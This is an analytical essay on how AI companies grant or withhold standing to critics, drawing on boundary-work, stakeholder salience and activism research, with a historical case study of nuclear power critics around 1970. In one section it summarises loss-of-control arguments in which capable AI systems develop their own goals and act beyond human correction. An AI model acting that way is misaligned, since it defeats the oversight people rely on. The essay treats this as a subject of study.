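# How AI companies choose which critics to answer, and how that choice shapes the framing of AI risk

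## What boundary-work is and who criticises AI companies

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) receive criticism from academics, users, trade unions, human rights groups and their own staff, but answer only some of it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, its head of alignment science wrote publicly the next day that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Four months earlier, Amnesty International had asked Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI about the human rights risks of military uses of their systems. OpenAI answered within a week, but Anthropic had not answered when Amnesty published OpenAI's reply.

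Many things could explain the difference. An employee can post a personal opinion in a minute, while a formal letter may pass through several departments and a lawyer. Coxon was a colleague with technical knowledge, and his subject was alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good. Or perhaps Anthropic's staff found his criticism more agreeable than Amnesty's. The choice of whom to answer may matter beyond the two parties, because the problems that companies take seriously could become the ones that researchers study and governments regulate. This choice concerns standing, the recognition that a person or group is entitled to have a criticism considered and answered. Sociologists of science have studied how scientists grant and refuse standing, and their main concept for it is boundary-work.

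### Gieryn's argument

Philosophers long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms of scientific communities, such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s some scholars had given up the search, because the proposed features were also found outside science or were missing from parts of it.

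The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people separate science from non-science every day. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Jobs, grants and public trust depend on these decisions, so demarcation is a practical problem for scientists whether or not philosophers ever solve it. Gieryn therefore studied how scientists describe science when they want something from the public or politicians, rather than what science is. He defined boundary-work as attributing selected qualities to science (to its practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation) in order to mark other activities, and the people who pursue them, as outside it.

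His main case is John Tyndall, who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to general audiences. British scientists at the time had few posts and poor facilities, and Tyndall faced two obstacles in asking for more support. One was the Church, which had authority over questions about nature and influence over education. In the 1860s the government still asked it for public prayers against cattle plague and cholera. The other was the success of engineers and craftsmen. Many Britons believed that practical men had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without much help from scientists, and saw little reason to pay for research.

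Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion when he contrasted it with religion. He encouraged a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. When he contrasted scientists with mechanics, he reversed several of these descriptions. He now called science theoretical. Brewers had learned from long experience which conditions produced good beer, but they did not know the reasons and so could not explain why it sometimes spoiled. He said that scientists wanted knowledge for its own sake, while mechanics wanted money, and that science, like Homer's *Iliad*, needed no practical justification.

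That last claim seems inconsistent with the first list, and Gieryn explains it by pointing to Tyndall's audience. Had Tyndall defended science only by its industrial products, William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, could have replied, as he often did, that the industrialists who stood to profit should pay for science. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's political and cultural elite, were also more likely to make room for science as a noble discipline than as a way of making money.

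Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of lying. Research really is both empirical and theoretical, and both useful and pursued for its own sake. These tensions, which Gieryn calls strains, let scientists choose among several defensible descriptions of their work, and their interests influence which one they choose. Similarly, an AI company's choice of which critics to answer can be self-serving even if its staff are sincere. This also makes the theory hard to test, because Gieryn infers the influence of interests largely from the fit between what Tyndall said and what he stood to gain, and a description that fits the speaker's interests may also be the one the evidence supports.

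The 1983 paper also describes two shorter cases. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull, out of lecture halls and learned societies by calling their theories untestable, their aims religious and their reliance on popular opinion unscientific. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic university research from its technological uses when arguing against government controls on publication, but linked the two when arguing for research funding.

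Boundary-work can also fail. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses for sixteen years and argued that its engineers had closed their minds to new ideas. He resigned in protest in 1882 after the engineers' recommendations prevailed over his.

### What boundary-work by a company would look like

Gieryn sorted boundary-work by its goal. In expansion, an occupation tries to gain authority over a domain that another occupation holds by contrasting itself favourably with that occupation, as Tyndall did with the clergy. An AI company would be doing this if it presented questions about rights, work or schooling as technical questions that model developers are best placed to settle.

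In monopolisation, some practitioners keep authority and resources for themselves by labelling others in the same field "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". A company would do the equivalent if it maintained that only people with access to its unreleased models can judge their dangers, and dismissed outside findings as amateur work for that reason. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), where he returned to phrenology and took up cold fusion, Gieryn used the term "expulsion" for contests in which both sides claim to be doing science and one denies that the other is. The two ideas overlap, but monopolisation concerns who ends up with the authority, while expulsion concerns whether a particular rival belongs in the field. A company expels a critic when it responds to a technical objection by calling the person who raised it an activist or an alarmist, without addressing the objection.

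Protection of autonomy means blaming outsiders for harmful consequences, so that regulators leave the profession alone. The Academy's panel did this when it traced leaks of military technology to espionage and equipment sales. An AI company would do it by attributing harm to the businesses and individuals who use its models. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers are far too free to pass liability to those who deploy their systems, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. A company would be doing boundary-work if it publicly justified a contract that shifts liability with a distinction between those who make a technology and those who merely use it, though the contract alone would not count.

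Gieryn's theory only partly applies to companies. He thought the same style was common among physicians, artists and craftsmen, but members of an occupation share training and a reputation. A company has customers to keep, investors to reassure and lawyers who may advise it to say nothing while a lawsuit is pending. Any of these can lead it to leave a letter unanswered, even if nobody there has judged whether the sender is a serious critic. Gieryn also worked from lectures, pamphlets and reports in which scientists explained why their rivals did not belong. A company that ignores a critic leaves no such text, so silence alone is weak evidence of boundary-work. Companies also employ scientists, who sometimes speak only for their profession or only for their firm.

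### Risk framing

Disputes over standing are often disputes over what the discussion is about. Risk framing means choosing which dangers, causes and remedies a discussion of risk is about. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that people treat AI risk as an objective property of models when it results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. They write that treating risk as a technical problem puts technical interventions ahead of questions of rights, accountability and remedy. They were responding to two weeks of news dominated by warnings of catastrophe from leaders of the top AI companies. The Joint Committee, reporting in the same month, concentrated instead on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its members heard about sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable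 cause.

The word "safety" can cover both framings. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that use it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated a safe system as one that independent auditors have checked for foreseeable harms, including discrimination, in ordinary use. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, was mainly about preventing mass casualties or very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that several communities can share without agreeing on its definition. Despite the similar name, this is closer to the opposite of boundary-work, because it helps groups cooperate across a boundary. The vagueness lets groups that want different things support the same executive order, and it also lets a company answer a question about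 safety in whichever sense it prefers.

Putting a danger to all of humanity first is a judgement about priorities, and it has to be argued for even if it is called technical. Every discussion has to be selective, and such a danger may deserve to come first.

### The critics and their objections

Some critics fear loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on this side, sets out their reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. They think it is possible, perhaps soon, to build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power. Unless developers align such machines with human values, the machines may develop other goals and put those first. These critics object that the companies keep building more capable systems although nobody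 has a convincing plan for aligning them, and a growing number want development to slow down.

Scholars of AI ethics object to deployment harm, meaning harm from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, injury to users or loss of work. They trace it more to the data, institutions and inequalities around a system than to a badly specified objective. When companies talk about aligning a model with human values, these scholars ask whose values. They tend to favour regulation and participation by affected people over purely technical fixes.

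Other critics have personal grievances. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that workers at outside firms review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Some people who do such work are also critics. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight-hour shifts in Kenya annotating pornography for a data company and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, whose members want better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements affect who becomes a critic, since workers who may not describe their job can hardly complain about it in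 public. Writers and artists object that companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. Amnesty's *Unlawful by design* raises a related objection on behalf of everyone whose personal data is online, and calls for a ban on generative AI systems that rely on unlawful bulk collection of data from the web.

Opponents of data centres object to the electricity, water and land they use. Opponents of military use object to AI in surveillance, targeting and autonomous weapons. Sceptics of AI's capabilities think the companies exaggerate what their products can do. Häggström cites Konstantine Arkoudas, who in 2023 compiled a long list of reasoning errors by OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer models have made much of that kind of evidence obsolete, so companies now have better grounds for setting it aside than they had in 2023.

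Company insiders are harder to place because they share objections with nearly all of these groups. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Axios reported in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the number at nearly a thousand. Workers at Microsoft and OpenAI worried they were helping with the "largest theft of labor" in history, according to a September 2026 headline in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

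In July, 1,134 employees of companies that build the most capable models published a letter calling for a new approach to regulating the automation of AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, so the industry's critics evidently include the head of one of its leading firms.

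The groups also overlap outside the companies. The Economic Policy Institute published a statement on AI whose signatories include the Communications Workers of America, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the research institute Data & Society, and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its warnings about extinction.

### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

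AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping research communities. Ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and present harm, and safety researchers on alignment and catastrophic risk. Each community has a standard complaint about the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the complaint against safety the distraction argument, which is that attention to speculative catastrophes takes talent, money and publicity away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. The complaint against ethics is the scoping argument, that demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. A company that preferred precise, testable criticism would for that reason alone answer safety researchers more often.

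Roytburg and Miller also measured the separation. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and traced who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. These figures support a real divide, though perhaps a less complete one than the 83.1% suggests, since by the same keywords 51% of those authors had done work touching on both subjects. Co-authorship also doesn't directly measure hostility between the camps.

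Häggström expected the two sides to accuse each other equally, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. People in that field sometimes describe catastrophic risk as a fiction; Meredith Whittaker called it a "ghost story". Häggström's survey is informal and he takes a side in the dispute. The asymmetry also has an innocent explanation, since people who already have the public's attention don't need to ask anyone to give it up. His evidence on the distraction argument is more useful. One study he cites found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during 2023, after open letters about extinction had filled the news. In an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethical problems. As Häggström says, neither study settles the matter, because much else happened in 2023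 and support expressed in an experiment is not the same as funding. But they count against assuming that ethical problems and catastrophic risk must compete for a fixed amount of concern.

The newsletter Transformer argued in 2024, in *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, that companies opposed to regulation gain from the quarrel between the ethics and safety communities. It said both communities had supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Its example was Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, who had urged people to concentrate on current problems such as detecting AI-generated content instead of "speculative future risks". Domino and Weedon found the opposite emphasis in company leaders' warnings two years later. Companies therefore do not all favour the same critics, and anyone who claims that the industry promotes talk of catastrophe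 to hide present harm has to explain why a Meta executive discouraged such talk.

### Replies and uptake

A company can respond to criticism by saying nothing, publishing a rebuttal, or conceding the point in whole or part. It can offer access, for instance by letting a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a company's model) examine a system before release. It can hire the critic or fund the critic's research. It can also sue or threaten to sue, and a critic who sues can force the company to answer in court.

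Silence is the most common response to criticism and the hardest to interpret. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invites companies to respond to allegations and publishes their replies. Its entry *OpenAI did not respond to the allegations* records that the company had not answered an April 2025 invitation to comment on reports of possible complicity in war crimes in Gaza. Another entry lists ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as not having responded about an audit in which leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation 32% of the time. These records show only that a company did not reply to one organisation; it may have replied elsewhere or changed its product without comment. Comparing several companies' responses can be more informative than looking at a single case. *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) reports that when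 Amnesty approached companies about discrimination, privacy and the environment for its work on generative AI, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, OpenAI and Meta answered and Google did not.

A reply is also different from uptake, which is a change in belief, research or practice made because of a criticism. In September 2023 American lawmakers wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the treatment of data workers, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. Some 24 unions and civil society groups then complained to the Senate majority leader about the companies' "failure to adequately answer", Computer Weekly reported. Two and a half years later Koebler found Kenyan data workers still campaigning over pay and trauma. Individual firms may have improved their terms in the meantime, but even a full answer to the lawmakers would not have shown whether they had.

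A group's ideas can also be adopted without the group receiving a reply or gaining standing. Physiological psychologists adopted some of the phrenologists' ideas about the brain, but the University of Edinburgh refused its chair of logic to George Combe, their most vocal advocate.

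## What makes a company answer one critic and not another

Management scholars, economists and sociologists have each tried to predict which critics a company will answer. They mostly studied companies that make or sell goods such as shoes, paper and hamburgers, so applying their theories to AI companies takes some guesswork.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

A large company affects more people than its managers can attend to. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) proposes that managers prioritize people's claims according to three attributes.

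Power is the ability to make a company do what it otherwise would not. A court can do this by force of law, a big customer by spending its money elsewhere, and a respected scientist by hurting the company's reputation. Legitimacy is the perception that a claim is proper by society's standards. Urgency means that a claim matters a great deal to the person making it and that delay would be harmful. All three depend on what managers perceive, so they may not see a critic as legitimate even if the critic's argument is excellent. The possible combinations of power, legitimacy and urgency produce seven classes.

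| Attributes | Class | What managers tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Power only | Dormant | Little, but they keep an eye on the claimant |
| Legitimacy only | Discretionary | Help if they feel like it |
| Urgency only | Demanding | Put up with the noise |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | Set up regular channels, such as an investor relations office |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Try to contain the threat |
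| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | Little, unless someone powerful takes up the claim |
| All three | Definitive | Respond at once |

Mitchell and colleagues' example of a demanding claimant is a lone picketer who blames a chemical company for the coming end of the world. The picketer irritates the managers, but they do nothing, regardless of whether the picketer is right. The paper's dependent claimants include the Alaskans whose coast the tanker Exxon Valdez polluted in 1989. These residents had a legitimate and urgent claim but needed the state government and the courts to pursue it for them.

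### Threats and partners

Economists have looked more closely at power. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) presents a theory of private politics, in which activists try to change a company's behaviour directly instead of through legislatures or courts. Activists have influence because the public might support their cause. A company may therefore give way out of fear, but it may also do so because the change is profitable or its managers think it right. Since these motives can produce the same concession, a friendly answer reveals little about why the company gave it.

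Companies can also benefit from working with activists. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) distinguishes confrontational strategies from cooperative ones. Wal-Mart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, and *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) argues that the company gained expertise, a better reputation and partial protection from more hostile environmental groups.

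In their model, two companies compete for one cooperative activist. The winner receives an endorsement worth *r* and makes a concession costing *x*. The loser suffers harm *h* from a confrontational activist's campaign. Winning is worth *r* − *x* and losing is worth −*h*, so a company should be willing to offer anything up to *r* + *h*. If an endorsement is worth $20, a threatened harm of $30 should raise offers to $50, and a harm of $52 should raise them to $72. The cooperative activist therefore gains whenever the confrontational activist threatens more harm, even though it makes no threats itself.

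Baron and colleagues then had people recruited online play these roles in a dispute about internet privacy, and obtained 837 usable responses. Offers rose with the threatened harm, though they averaged $8 to $14 below the predicted amounts. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the harm went up. They also told the players that a partnership would protect a company from attack, so the experiment cannot show that it does so in real life. More surprisingly, 69% of those playing the cooperative activist chose the company that already had a basic privacy policy, although the two companies' offers to them were equally good on average. A modest record of good behaviour may let a company win a partner with a smaller offer.

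Companies seem to judge a critic's methods separately from its credibility. Baron and colleagues describe a survey by the trade publication GreenBiz that asked businesses to rate environmental groups. Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network, which runs aggressive campaigns against companies, both received middling scores for credibility, but GreenBiz classed Greenpeace as a "useful resource" and the Network among "the uninvited".

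### How earlier critics help later ones

A company's treatment of critics can change over time. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 American companies from 1993 to 2009. They drew the sample at random from companies founded before 1990 that appeared in the Fortune 500, a list of the country's largest companies, during those years. They counted 210 boycotts and collected the proposals on social issues that shareholders submitted for a vote at annual meetings.

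Such proposals almost never win. Of 1,181 submitted to the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014, only four received a majority. A failed proposal can still be useful. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) gives the example of McDonald's, which began using paper cups in its American stores within two years of a failed 2011 proposal to replace foam cups. These proposals are useful to researchers because companies have to respond on the record. If a company agrees to the request, the shareholder withdraws the proposal. Otherwise, the company can let it go to a vote or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, for permission to exclude it.

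McDonnell and colleagues turned these responses into a receptivity score between −1 and 1. The score uses the number of proposals a company accepted (*P*), the number it tried to exclude (*N*) and the total it received (*V*). It is (*P*² − *PN*)/*V*² if *P* is larger than *N*, (*PN* − *N*²)/*V*² if *N* is larger, and zero if they are equal. A company that received five proposals, accepted three, tried to exclude one and let one go to a vote would score (9 − 3)/25, or 0.24.

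Companies that faced more boycotts and proposals in one year were more likely in the next to publish their first social responsibility report or to create a board committee on the subject. Each additional challenge raised the odds of a first report by about 16% (coefficient 0.151) and the odds of a committee by about 26% (coefficient 0.235). The estimate for reports is less than twice its standard error, so it is fairly uncertain.

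To test whether these measures changed later behaviour, McDonnell and colleagues matched 121 companies that adopted one with 121 that had been about as likely to adopt one but did not. Adopters' receptivity rose by 0.232 relative to their matches, roughly the difference between the company in the example above and one that lets every proposal go to a vote. A gap of similar size remained four years after adoption. Most of the 0.232 arose because the matched companies' receptivity fell by 0.147; the adopters' own rose by only about 0.085.

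McDonnell and colleagues think a report gives outsiders facts to use against the company, and a committee makes particular directors responsible for listening. Their main example is Nike, which resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, then adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and both a report and a committee in 2001. A change of leadership could also produce both a committee and a friendlier attitude, and the matching cannot rule that out. The adopters became easier to deal with, but there was no clear sign that they behaved better, since outside ratings of their social responsibility did not improve relative to their matches. An AI company's safety committee or published safety policy might have a similar effect, though the 2015 measure covers only critics who own shares.

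### Radical flanks

A critic's chance of getting an answer can also depend on what another critic is doing at the time. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines the term as the harm or benefit that a movement's radicals bring to the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates. He developed the idea in studies of the American civil rights movement. According to Chenoweth and Schock (2017), Haines and others argued that the rise of Black Power and the urban riots increased support and funding for moderate organisations. In *Southern Changes*, a reviewer of his 1988 book notes that he also counted the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 as benefits, since Congress passed them during a racial crisis and they met old demands of the moderates. The reviewer objected that Haines's choice of organisations was hard to follow, which matters because his case rests mostly on comparing their incomes.

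Companies sometimes respond to a radical critic by cooperating with a more moderate one. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) reports that the office supplier Staples chose to cooperate with the Environmental Defense Fund when the Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott against it over deforestation. The paper also describes the opposite effect, in which radicals discredit everyone near them. British newspapers and broadcasters treated moderate and radical animal rights activists as one group, and the moderates lost influence. The environmental group Earth First suffered similar damage when more radical animal liberation activists joined its campaigns.

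Grandy and Hiatt studied American hydropower licences from 1987 to 2019 to find what determines which of the two effects occurs. Where state law gave regulators wide discretion, facing both formal objections and protests lengthened a project's wait for a licence by 90%, or about four years. Where regulators had little discretion, it shortened the wait by 33%. Grandy and Hiatt argue that officials who are free to decide will also be blamed, so they give something to the moderates to quiet the radicals, while officials with little freedom can blame the legislature. Both tactics occurred together in fewer than 2% of the observations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

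AI companies are mostly free to decide whom they meet. If the same reasoning holds for them, the presence of critics who want AI development stopped should make those who only want AI tested look like attractive partners. But Haines points out that outsiders decide who counts as radical, and a company can try to influence that decision by describing a critic as extreme.

### Four critics of an AI company

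Suppose four critics write to the same AI company in the same month. The ratings below are illustrative guesses about how its managers would see each critic.

| Critic | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing laboratory researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| Contracted evaluator | Yes | Yes | Only before a release | Dominant, then definitive |
| Group of data workers | No | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
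| Fairness scholar | No | Yes | No | Discretionary |

The researcher has inside knowledge, former colleagues who may also leave, and reporters calling. The evaluator depends on the company for access, but could delay a launch by reporting an unfavourable finding just before it. The data workers' complaints are urgent, but a contractor employs them and can replace them. The scholar has good credentials and a published paper, but the paper's argument is not time-sensitive.

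On these ratings, the company answers the researcher first and the evaluator second, though the evaluator moves up as a release approaches. It answers the data workers only if someone such as a lawmaker takes up their complaint, and the scholar only when staff have spare time. This order changes easily. If a regulator cited the scholar's paper in an investigation, the scholar would gain power and urgency even though the paper was the same. If managers regarded pay as purely the contractor's business, the data workers would lose their legitimacy and join the picketer in the "demanding" group.

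This flexibility is also a weakness, because anyone who rates critics after learning who got a reply can make the theory fit. The ratings fit the quick public answer Jacob Coxon received when he left Anthropic, but a proper test would need ratings from people who did not know which critics had received replies.

### Salience or boundary-work

If boundary-work explains the selection, the company will instead favour critics whose questions let it display its expertise. This produces much the same order for these four critics. The researcher and the evaluator raise technical problems that the company's scientists can discuss with authority. Discussing wages requires no knowledge of how to train a model, so answering the data workers adds nothing to the company's standing as an expert.

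The fairness scholar is more useful for telling the theories apart. Two scholars could have equal reputations and equally little power, but raise different kinds of criticism. One reports that a model makes more errors about some groups than others, which is a measurement problem that engineers can take over. The other asks why engineers should decide what counts as fair. Under Mitchell and colleagues' theory, the two are equally salient, while boundary-work implies that the company will answer the one with the measurement problem. A letter from lawmakers would allow a similar comparison, since all its questions come from the same people with the same deadline. If the company answered the technical questions fully and the others vaguely, salience could not explain the difference. This comparison would only work if the questions carried similar legal risks and were about equally easy to answer.

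The comparison can also hold the objection fixed and change who makes it. Suppose a company ignored the data workers for a year, then answered the same complaint within a week when a major customer repeated it. Power would explain much of the difference and boundary-work little, because the subject had not changed. Both processes could operate in one company. Mitchell and colleagues take managers' views of legitimacy as given, and boundary-work may be one way managers form them.

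### Ordinary reasons for silence

A company may also leave a critic unanswered because its staff have too many letters to answer, a reason that has little to do with power or expertise. If so, replies should slow down for critics of every kind, especially around a product launch. Answering may also attract more letters, since McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists most often target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to earlier challenges. Workload is a weaker explanation for a company worth billions of dollars, which can hire more people to handle letters.

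If a company is silent because of legal advice, its silence should begin around the time a lawsuit becomes likely and extend to friendly critics who raise the same subject. A company that has already published a full answer also has little reason to repeat it for each new critic. That explanation is easier to check, because readers can look for the earlier answer and see whether it addresses the point.

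Some arguments are weak, and a company that answered all of them would have less time for the good ones. But its staff have a stake in judging which arguments are weak, so the company's silence on an argument is easier to defend when independent specialists also find it weak.

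## Nuclear power and its critics, 1969 to 1979

Around 1970, American nuclear officials rejected several criticisms that outside specialists later reviewed, so the officials' judgement can be checked. The officials worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that made nuclear weapons and funded much of the country's research on radiation. A 1954 law also made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Later in the 1970s, a British judge heard similar arguments over a plant at Windscale in Cumbria.

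### Gofman and Tamplin

In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed about 375,000 American infants. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, checked the claim and judged it at least a hundred times too high. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but disliked Tamplin's own estimate that fallout might have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division, suggested that Tamplin publish the rebuttal in the magazine *Environment* and send the estimate to a technical journal, but Tamplin refused.

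Tamplin and his superior, John Gofman, then turned to nuclear power. Gofman was a chemist and physician who had studied under Glenn Seaborg, by then the AEC's chairman. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average radiation dose of 0.17 rem a year, on top of medical and natural radiation. Americans already received about 0.1 rem a year from natural sources. In October 1969, Gofman and Tamplin told a meeting in San Francisco that if everyone received the permitted dose, 17,000 more Americans would develop cancer each year. They urged the government to cut the limit at least tenfold.

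Calabrese (2023) reconstructs the arithmetic in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. A dose of 0.17 rem a year from birth to age 30 adds up to about 5 rem. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rem would raise it by 5%. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, so a 5% increase meant 14 more cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among the roughly 100 million people over 30. They added 2,000 because children are more sensitive to radiation, for a total of 16,000, slightly below the figure Walker gives. They later doubled their estimate to 32,000 by assuming that each rem did twice as much damage.

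Nearly everything depended on the 1% figure. The firm human data came from doses of around 100 rem and above, so for lower doses Gofman and Tamplin assumed that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. This assumption is now called the linear no-threshold model.

The AEC answered Gofman and Tamplin at length. Its staff pointed to evidence that a dose spread over many years does less harm than the same dose received at once. They also said the whole population could never receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a plant's boundary. One commissioner estimated that all the plants operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year. Gofman and Tamplin agreed that actual doses were far below the limit. The AEC was partly answering a different question, about what the plants released, when the critics had asked what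 the rules allowed.

Other replies questioned the critics' credentials. Totter told the *Los Angeles Times* that Gofman and Tamplin could raise no new questions because they had done no relevant experiments themselves. This resembles what Gieryn called monopolisation, because it would exclude people who can find a mistake in published data without having collected any. The critics were no more polite. Gofman said of AEC officials that there was "not a shred of honesty in any one of them".

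The commissioners decided that other scientists should criticise Gofman and Tamplin, but that the AEC should not restrict what the two men said. A manager at Livermore nevertheless pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper that called for a halt to building new plants. In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that the laboratory had transferred eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff. Livermore cited budget cuts and scientific priorities, but Gofman had lost only two of his twelve. Walker concludes that the laboratory cut Tamplin's staff in retaliation, though he could not establish who ordered it. His judgement carries some weight because the AEC's successor sponsored his history, and because he is otherwise hard on Gofman and Tamplin, whom he considers self-righteous and often inaccurate.

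Meanwhile, the AEC was moving towards the critics' position. In June 1971 it proposed design targets that in effect cut the public's permitted exposure about a hundredfold, ten times the reduction the critics had first asked for. The AEC denied that it was responding to them, and it did have other reasons. Its regulatory staff had begun work on tighter limits before the controversy, and it feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first. But Walker doubts that the AEC would have defied the nuclear industry and Congress's atomic energy committee without public pressure.

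Some AEC staff were rejecting Gofman and Tamplin's proposal for a tenfold cut in the limits while colleagues in the regulatory division proposed a larger one. This is close to a comparison of the same objection from different speakers, but the first group seems not to have known about the second. The congressional committee also blocked the regulatory staff's numbers in early 1970, so tighter limits met resistance even when insiders proposed them quietly.

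Gofman and Tamplin's complaints also led the government to commission a review from the National Academy of Sciences, which published it in November 1972. The Academy's *Summary and Recommendations* estimated that 5 rem over 30 years would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had counted cases rather than deaths. The United States had a little over half as many cancer deaths as new cases each year, so 17,000 cases would mean roughly 10,000 deaths, which is above the Academy's best estimate but within its range. An estimate of 32,000 cases would mean about 18,000 deaths, which is above the range.

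The Academy's committee called the existing limit "unnecessarily high". It also expected nuclear power to give the average American less than 0.001 rem a year, if engineers prevented serious accidents and managed the waste. By the committee's method, a dose of 0.001 rem a year would most likely cause about 35 deaths a year, with an upper estimate of about 90. The plants released little radiation in normal operation, as the AEC had said, but Gofman and Tamplin had been right that the limit was much too loose.

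Calabrese disputes this vindication. He says supporters of the linear model dominated the committee, and he cites a statistician at the National Cancer Institute who thought Gofman's estimates were ten times too high even under Gofman's assumptions. Calabrese is a prominent opponent of the linear model. *Nuclear Power Reforms* reports that he strongly supports President Trump's orders to loosen radiation standards, so the scientific dispute has continued after both critics' careers ended.

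The dispute changed what officials meant by radiation risk. They had set the old limit to prevent genetic damage to later generations. The Academy's committee said officials could no longer assume that this was the greater danger, and cancer among exposed people became a standard measure of risk. According to Calabrese, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted the linear model for radiation and then extended it to chemicals that cause cancer. Gofman and Tamplin's arguments had a great deal of influence, but the two men lost their standing and eventually left Livermore.

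### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system is supposed to flood the core before the fuel melts. Until 1966, regulators relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if emergency cooling failed. They then realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the building, which made it much more important that emergency cooling worked.

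By early 1971 the AEC had reason to doubt that emergency cooling would work. A small mock-up had failed some tests, and the results suggested that emergency water could bypass the core while the pressure was still falling. Researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory also found problems with the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers said the tubes would swell by no more than 60% in an accident, but at Oak Ridge the swelling could exceed 100%, enough to obstruct the water. Manufacturers also said the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950.

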